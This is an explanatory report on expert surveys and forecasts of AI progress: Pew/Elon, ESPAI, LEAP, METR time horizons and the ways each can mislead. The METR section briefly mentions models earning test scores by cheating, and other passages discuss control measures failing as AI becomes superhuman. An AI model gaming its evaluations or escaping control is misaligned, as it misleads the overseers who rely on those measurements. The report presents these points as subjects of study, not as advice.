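# How far experts agree that AI will advance quickly, and where they disagree

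## What is the agreement about, and who shares it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have surveyed one another about the future of AI for about a decade, and economists, professional forecasters and foreign policy experts have since joined in. Most respondents expect AI systems to become much more capable within the next several years. But some think AI already matches people at intellectual work while others think it never will, and they disagree as widely about jobs, danger and what governments should do.

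Anderson and Rainie (2023) wrote in *The Future of Human Agency* that there is "general agreement" that AI systems "will quickly increase in speed and sophistication" by 2035. That is their own framing, and the experts did not vote on it. In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University had asked invited experts a different question, whether the AI systems of 2035 will leave people easily in control of most decisions they make with technology's help. Of the 540 who answered, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes. Because these were invited experts who chose to reply, the percentages describe only those 540 people. Still, most later work shows the same pattern, in which experts almost all agree that AI will advance quickly but disagree about where that will lead.

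Stated more carefully, the shared claim is that over the coming years AI systems will succeed at a wider range of tasks, and at longer and harder ones, with visible gains from one year to the next. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly surveys experts, forecasters and the US public, asked how long a software task the best AI model would complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median answer in every group was between 3 and 4 hours, at least a doubling in about eight months.

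The claim does not include a date for AI that matches people or an order in which abilities will arrive. Predicting wages or growth from it also requires a theory of how businesses adopt new tools. The claim also leaves open whether the outcome will be safe. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that 68 percent of the researchers who answered their 2023 survey thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

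### Who counts as an expert

The largest surveys go to people who publish research. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues since 2016 through its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. These researchers know how the methods work and where they fail, but few have a record as forecasters, and many do not work on the largest systems. Frontier companies publish less and less at the venues the survey samples, so their researchers are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

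PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* raises the suspicion that the experts in a 2024 Pew survey, who were US-based authors and presenters at AI conferences, were simply talking up their own field. Of these experts, 73 percent thought AI would be good for jobs, against 23 percent of US adults. The suspicion is fair on whether AI is a good thing, but only up to a point, since similar shares of both groups want more control and regulation of AI, as Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* notes. It is weaker on the pace of progress, because people with nothing to gain from promoting AI give similar answers.

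Staff of AI companies see models before release and use them all day, but their salaries, and often their shares, also depend on the expectations they voice. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's employees with US adults in *The AI expectations gap*, a study that Anthropic published. Among the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by then. Inside knowledge or self-interest could explain the gap, as could the fact that people who expect a lot from AI apply for jobs at AI companies.

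The companies' spending does not settle the matter either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the firms investing most are often the firms with the boldest forecasts, so the money and the forecasts are not independent evidence. (Their review, for the research organisation RAND, is itself a sign of the times: language models drafted most of the text and people checked it.)

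Economists know how earlier technologies spread, and how slowly. In US manufacturing, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. Economists have less direct knowledge of AI systems and less money at stake in them, but they work from precedent and may be slow to notice a case without one. Many have doubted that AI is causing job losses yet. But *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which economists, tech workers and professional forecasters all expected significant advances in capability by 2030.

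Policy specialists know institutions but mostly rely on others to understand the technology. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published a survey of 350 foreign policy experts. Only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. The experts were almost evenly split on who will be able to build the most advanced systems in 2035, with 46 percent expecting a few actors and 54 percent expecting dozens of states and other groups. People who advise governments for a living have some reason to see problems that call for government, which may affect their view that governance is failing.

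Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually without a background in AI. That record makes them a useful check on everyone else, and on some questions they expect faster progress than the specialists do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at the same success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But the superforecasters' record comes from short-term, precisely worded questions. It is unknown whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighing it against technical knowledge.

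Agreement among people with such different stakes is better evidence than a large majority within any one of these groups. But it is weaker evidence than five independent judgments would be, because they all look at the same charts and read one another's work.

### The terms they use

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches or beats skilled people across most intellectual work. Each survey defines it differently, so a forecast of AGI means very little without the definition used. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. In that poll, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists and 3.9 percent said nobody can build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai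 mare risc al AI*. Some other writers reserve the term for systems that can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

AI Impacts uses two terms of its own. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* arrives when machines could carry out every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In the 2024 round, the middle answer for occupations was 56 years later than the one for tasks, and the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, Portfolio reports. Sarma and colleagues read the question about occupations as one about economic deployment as well as ability, but the wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is "fully automatable", which concerns what machines could do, not what employers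 will have done. A likelier explanation is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded. An older survey also used the term HLMI for an easier milestone, machines that can do *most* professions at least as well as a *typical* person.

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. If this made progress many times faster within a few years, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*. How much AI must do to count as recursively self-improving also depends on the definition. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research. Cybernews required only that a system help create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. Under that definition, 26.2 percent of its respondents said recursive self-improvement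 exists today.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. Much apparent disagreement comes from this gap. An AI researcher who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

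A person's *p(doom)* is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The ESPAI question covers permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so someone who answers 10 percent may think extinction itself is much less likely.

### How to read a median

Suppose five experts predict when AGI will arrive, and their answers are 2028, 2032, 2045, 2070 and "never". The *median* is 2045, the middle one when the answers are listed from earliest to latest. Survey researchers prefer medians partly because they can't calculate an average when someone answers "never".

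A headline would report the median as "Experts expect AGI in 2045", though only one of the five expects that. Two expect it much sooner, one 25 years later, and one not at all. The median would stay the same if the second expert moved from 2032 to 2044, or the fourth from 2070 to "never". The headline would also be the same if the five experts almost completely agreed, answering 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046 and 2047.

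*Quartiles*, the points a quarter and three quarters of the way through the ordered answers, show some of the spread that the median leaves out. For the first five experts they are 2032 and 2070, so the middle half of the answers covers 38 years. For the second five they are 2044 and 2046.

That spread is between people, but each person is also uncertain, and a *probability forecast* shows how much. The forecaster gives chances for several years instead of naming one. Astral Codex Ten again has an example, with AGI defined as AI intelligent enough for 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs: a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Reporting this as "Alexander predicts 2034" leaves out the 25 percent chance that AGI comes by 2027 and the equal chance that it comes after 2045 or never. The gap from the median to the upper quartile is eleven years, compared with seven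 from the lower quartile to the median, which makes sense because delays have no upper limit.

Many forecasts are also conditional. ESPAI respondents estimate dates for HLMI on the assumption that scientific work continues without major disruption, so they should disregard any expectation that a war or a worldwide ban will stop AI research.

### Two people who both expect rapid progress

Daniel Kokotajlo is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor; they expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. Both pieces came out in April 2025. That July, several of the authors attended a workshop where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. The two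 teams then described the views they share in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

Both men thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability test that the leading companies then cited in their technical reports. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Neither would have been very surprised if AI in 2029 still could not reliably book a flight on an ordinary website.

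Narayanan and Kokotajlo also disagree about what a high test score shows. Narayanan thinks the tests are poor measures of real jobs, and expects people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 more years. Kokotajlo agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and he sees some of the tests as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his group, the AI Futures Project, expected a loop of recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to end with models so capable that most objections about what AI cannot do would no longer apply. Narayanan doubts that the loop would get that far, because he thinks AI has to learn from use in the world and a cleverer design does not speed that up.

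Their views on safety follow from this. Both think nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act in line with human values and expectations. Narayanan expects other forms of control to help manage the consequences, while Kokotajlo expects those controls to fail as systems become superhuman. They also agree on several policies, including independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.

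Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he changed his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. By November 2026 the group had published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

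Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found no statistically significant difference in how well respondents had forecast 2025 between those who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and those who expected it later.

### Those who reject the claim, or accept little of it

The linguist Emily Bender comes closest to rejecting the agreement outright. She and her colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for systems that produce fluent language by matching patterns in their training data, without understanding it. On that view, a rising test score may show little more than better imitation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, doubts that deep learning, the method behind all the leading systems, can reach general intelligence, however far companies develop it.

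Other experts accept a weaker form of the agreement. Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. He argues that today's language models cannot reach that level because they lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan. Playtech reports that 52.4 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll likewise thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AGI "a decade away" in 2025. That sounded cautious at the time, but Sarma and colleagues observe that mainstream surveys of the 2010s gave later dates. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scores are rising but dispute what follows from that.

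## How do we know that experts expect rapid progress?

Most of the evidence comes from three projects. The Pew Research Center and Elon University canvass experts they invite. AI Impacts runs ESPAI, a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members answer new questions every month. The phrase "general agreement" comes from a Pew report, but the canvassing behind that report is the weakest of the three sources of evidence that experts agree.

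### The Pew and Elon canvassings

In summer 2022, Pew and Elon ran their fifteenth joint canvassing on the future of the internet. They invited people from a database of experts, including academics, entrepreneurs and staff of technology businesses, government bodies, foundations and think tanks. Anderson and Rainie call the canvassing nonscientific and the sample nonrandom, and people with strong feelings about human agency were probably more eager than others to reply.

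The control question, whether "smart machines, bots and systems" would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control", is about design and incentives. Someone who expects slow progress and someone who expects superhuman machines could both answer no, so we can infer little from the 56 to 44 percent split about how capable the respondents thought AI would be.

The "general agreement" comes from a different source. In the web version of the report, Anderson and Rainie linked those two words to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI), a survey of researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The sentence is therefore based on responses from 738 AI researchers, not from the 540 people in the canvassing. Anyone who cites the Pew report and ESPAI as separate findings of agreement is counting ESPAI twice.

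The respondents seem to have taken progress for granted, though the canvassing may have prompted them to. Anderson and Rainie introduce it by stating that smart machines "will continue those advances" that the internet began, and respondents may have read this before answering. One respondent, Ayden Férdeline, wrote that the systems of 2035 "will invariably be more sophisticated", in a passage that Humanity in Action quotes. Most respondents also agreed that people would rely on digital tools for more and more of their decisions, but this is an expectation about use and could come true with only modest technical progress.

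Respondents argued mainly about who would own and regulate the systems, whether they expected people to keep control or lose it. Those who expected people to lose control said that powerful companies and governments have little reason to share it, and that people already trade it for convenience. Those who expected people to keep control thought that customers would demand it or the law would require it. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that within a decade regulators would shut down systems that failed high standards of oversight. Only a few of the published answers depend on what AI can do. Jon Lebkowsky, a digital strategist, expected people to stay in charge of important decisions because he doubted that AI would ever progress enough to judge tone, nuance and priority well.

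The canvassing closed in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Elon University later ran a similar canvassing of its own on the effects of AI by 2040. Respondents answered in late 2023, so the results are now mainly useful as a record of what such people thought in the first year after ChatGPT's release.

### The survey of AI authors

For the 2024 round of ESPAI, AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published in 2023 at one or more of six leading venues (five conferences and one journal). It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu. AI Impacts describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents in its 2023 round.

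The researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, as SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* also notes. The answers therefore predate all of today's leading models.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents, from 5 to 50 percent. It also words many questions in more than one way to find out how much the wording affects the answers. For questions about dates, it asks half the respondents how many years it will take until there is a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that AI can do something. It asks the other half how likely this is within 10, 20 and 50 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023 the first group put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away,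 while the second put it 34 years away. Because AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, a difference this large almost certainly comes from the wording.

The published dates combine both versions. The researchers at AI Impacts fit a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then average the curves. The headline year is when the average curve reaches 50 percent, which may not be a year that many respondents would have named. If half of them were sure of 2030 and the other half sure of 2090, the average would be 50 percent from 2030 until 2090.

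### What the authors said about progress

Two ESPAI results bear directly on rapid progress, and the first is about the past. AI Impacts asked researchers which area of AI they had worked in longest, and whether progress there had been faster in the first or second half of their time in it. In 2016, 67 percent chose the second half and 10 percent the first. The figures were 56 and 18 percent in 2022, and 60 and 17 percent in 2023.

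In all three rounds, far more researchers had seen progress speed up than slow down. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. That is a reasonable reading, but the "second half" of a career covers different years for different people. It began in 2013 for someone who started in 2003, and in 2021 for someone who started in 2019. People may also remember recent advances better than older ones. The share who saw an acceleration was lower in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, than in 2016.

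In 2023 AI Impacts listed 39 tasks and asked respondents when AI would be able to do them. A task counted as feasible once a lab with the best resources could have AI doing it within a year of deciding to try. In the combined forecast, 33 of the 39 tasks had at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. These included folding laundry, building an entire website for processing payments, and writing a new song that listeners could not tell from a real one by a hit artist such as Taylor Swift. Each respondent judged only four tasks, so about 250 people forecast each one.

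The task forecasts are the best evidence in ESPAI that researchers expect rapid progress, because the tasks are concrete and varied and the forecasts cover a short period. They also don't depend on what counts as human-level AI. But researchers' expectations have not moved steadily in one direction. Of the 18 tasks that were already in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecasts in the newer rounds than in 2016, and 3 had earlier ones.

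### Who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. That would not matter if they held the same views as those who did, but there is no way to check whether they do.

Critics of the survey have mostly disputed its figures on extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. They worry that researchers who fear AI are more eager to fill in a survey about it. Grace, in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the 2023 round, thinks this bias is small. Her team wrote to every author it could find contact details for, offered payment (typically $50) and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of the people who started the survey, 95 percent reached the last page, and on average 96 percent of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts showed each question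 to only some participants, which can make it look as though people skipped questions.

She also defends the response rate, which was 15 percent in 2023. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but rates fell as the invitation list grew. For a list of more than 20,000 people, the analysis would predict about 10 percent. A more recent survey of AI researchers, with over 4,000 respondents, had a response rate of 4 percent.

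Her strongest argument is that people who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of fear, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5 percent, the same as everyone else's. Only about one respondent in ten called the topic a particular interest.

In some other samples, people do select themselves for their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI was around 50 percent, ten times that of the AI researchers. Some of that gap may come from changes to the wording, the answer format and the two years between the surveys, but surely not most of it. Also in 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published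 video interviews with current and former staff of AI companies, whom it found through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania, Palisade admits that mostly people with something to say agreed to take part.

Grace's reply works well for risk but less well for the pace of progress. From the invitation, researchers could tell that the survey was about AI progress, but not that it asked about extinction. Those who think the field is stalling may have been less willing to spend fifteen minutes on it, and comparing people by how much they have thought about social effects would not reveal this. Sarma and colleagues also warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Even a 100 percent response rate would not remove that bias, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it.

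The size of this distortion depends on how much more likely some groups were to respond than others. In a forum discussion of the 2023 round, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested working through an example in which people concerned about risk are three times as likely to respond as others. The same calculation can be applied to the pace of progress. In 2023, 60 percent of respondents had seen progress speed up, 17 percent had seen it slow down, and 23 percent had seen neither. If the first group was three times as likely to respond as the others, dividing its 60 by three and recalculating the shares gives 33, 28 and 38 percent of the people AI Impacts invited. The first group would no longer be a majority and would only narrowly outnumber those who had seen a slowdown. If it was one and a half times as likely to respond, its share would be exactly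 half.

There is no evidence that the bias is anywhere near threefold. AI Impacts looked up demographic details for many of the people who did not reply and found smaller differences. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who took their first degree in Asia replied at 84 percent of the average rate. Those who did reply expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so a sample that represented this group proportionally would have expected faster progress. But these are demographic differences, and nobody has measured whether people with different opinions about progress reply at different rates.

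Paying researchers more to respond would be a better test. One participant in the forum discussion suggested inviting a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each perhaps $100. Grace proposes paying some respondents much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If reluctant researchers gave the same answers when paid enough to take part, most of the worry about non-response would disappear.

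ESPAI is much better evidence of what AI researchers believe than of what will happen, and better sampling would not change that. Grace points out that the researchers' predictions vary so widely that most individual researchers must be fairly inaccurate, although the group as a whole could still be right. She treats the results as rough estimates.

### The repeated panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in 2025 with 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the US public. The experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. Unlike AI Impacts, the institute decides who is eminent enough to join. That makes the sample harder to check, but it also includes people who never publish at AI conferences.

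The main advantage of a panel is that the same people answer again later. When ESPAI's results change between rounds, researchers may have changed their minds or different researchers may have replied. LEAP can separate the two by comparing only those who answered both times. The drawback is that people drop out. The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP with 339 experts, but only 264 people, including superforecasters, completed both the first wave in summer 2025 and the eighth in spring 2026. Those who stay are probably the people most interested in AI forecasting.

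In both waves, the institute asked panelists how large an effect AI will have had on society by 2040. They answered using the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10, a "technology of the epoch", is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the institute used these to calculate an expected level. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance to level 7 and 50 percent to level 9 has an expected level of 8, even though they gave level 8 no chance.

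| Panelists who answered both times | Mean expected level, summer 2025 | Mean expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| US public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved most, and had nearly caught up with the experts by spring 2026. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also rose, from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade", with 38 percent, to "technology of the century", with 43 percent by spring 2026.

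The 53 percent is the share of experts who thought level 8, at which AI is as important as electricity, was more likely than any other single level. It is not the probability of level 8, which the experts put at 35 percent on average. They gave another 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, for a total of a 70 percent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040.

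The shift between the waves was also gradual. Of the panelists, 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent moved up and 11 percent moved down by more than a level. The means need careful interpretation, because calculating them requires treating the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from electricity to agriculture, and it is not obvious what that would mean.

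More importantly, the scale measures AI's effect on society, which depends on how widely and well AI is used as well as on how capable it is. An expert could choose level 8 because they expect AI to improve enormously, or because they expect businesses to spend fifteen years making good use of AI not much better than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI to electricity when they argue that it is a *normal* technology, so they could pick the same level as an expert who expects a much faster transformation. The answers therefore show broad agreement that AI will be very important, but they are only indirect evidence that experts expect it to improve quickly.

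Other LEAP questions are about progress itself. According to Portfolio.hu, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. The median expert does expect progress, but much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

### A correction about "rapid progress"

The institute asked LEAP's experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" AI progress, the fastest scenario it had described to them, as the best match for what had happened. The average prediction was 23 percent of panelists. Readers in 2025 could easily have mistaken this for a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030, and the institute corrected that reading.

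One expert might be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and 77 percent will choose a slower one. Another might think there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be so fast that every member chooses the rapid scenario, and that otherwise none will. Both would predict an average share of 23 percent, so the published figure doesn't show whether an expert sees no chance that a majority will call progress rapid or a 23 percent chance that everyone will.

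The institute had good reason to ask indirectly, since nobody can look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", and a panel vote gives it a way to score the forecasts. But each answer then mixes a forecast about AI with a forecast about other people's opinions. The institute's later question about AGI asked for the probability that more than half of panelists will agree that AGI exists. That answer also depends on a vote, but it is at least a probability.

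### Agreement among the writers of a joint report

More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI. It shows a different kind of agreement from a survey, because its contributors had to settle on text they could publish together, whereas survey respondents answer alone. Working this way tends to remove careless answers, but it can also lead to cautious wording that hides disagreement.

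The contributors openly disagree about how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become and how well current safeguards will hold up. But they agree that capabilities "are improving faster than many experts anticipated". One of their examples is that, after the first edition appeared in January 2025, several AI systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level for the first time. They agree most firmly about what has already happened, and they offer no common forecast of how fast AI will improve.

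## How have forecasts compared with what happened?

Enough forecast dates have passed to check whether experts underestimated AI. Panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Famous predictions by individuals have mostly been too early, and many of those were about jobs and everyday use. Several of the forecasts depend on one measure, the *time horizon*, so the comparison starts with how researchers calculate it.

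### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

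METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow person affects less than an ordinary average. For example, if two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

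Next, METR has the model attempt each of the same tasks several times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. METR originally ran about eight attempts per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and now runs six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers look for scores the model got by cheating.

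Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. With a logarithm, going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as the same step as going from 4 to 8 hours. The curve amounts to a short formula for the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{odds of success} = (h/t)^{b}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds of success are 1, or a 50 percent chance. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which the odds are 4.

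For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong. Together, these figures imply that *b* is about 0.8, so doubling a task's length cut GPT-5's odds of success by a little over 40 percent. It would have had a 36 percent chance of completing a task of about four and a half hours.

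The curve averages over very different tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### What the test leaves out

METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, like a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the code would often be much faster, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need in their everyday work.

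Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, mainly because he considers the tasks unrealistic. A program has to be able to score them, they involve no other people or agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin also calls the human sample small and biased, because METR drew it from its own peers.

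If the people METR timed were all three times too slow, every model's horizon would be three times too long, but horizons would still double in the same time. Unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because AI could be improving faster at tidy tasks than at messy ones.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth, but the horizons differed greatly between areas. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of ten hours for one kind of work and a few minutes for another.

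### The series so far

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number taking eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This raised GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 55 percent, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. The table uses the expanded set.

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
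| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's values from January. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March, so its current values differ somewhat. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra forecasts AI progress and now works at METR.

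In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's horizon, and it was running out of tasks that the best models fail. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 at least some of the time. The times for long tasks are also less certain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

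Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein on the wide interval for Opus 4.6: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical accident.

Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. Cotra also doubts that METR's measure makes sense for much longer tasks. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can share a month-long project, and they almost have to share one that takes years. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If most year-long projects are really collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep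 making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in it that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where they needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also scored philosophical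 arguments less well than people did.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR gets very different doubling times depending on where it starts the trend.

| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

With the older tasks, the last two doubling times were 165 and 109 days. The trend sped up with those tasks too, but the new ones make the change look larger. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used the older tasks and estimated a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Many people now round the doubling time to four months for the recent trend and seven months for the longer one.

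In the table of models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours a year later. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every 3.3 months. The doubling time over that year was five months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 is at the bottom of its interval, and two months if it is at the top. Progress was probably faster than one doubling every seven months, but the data are too imprecise to show exactly how much faster.

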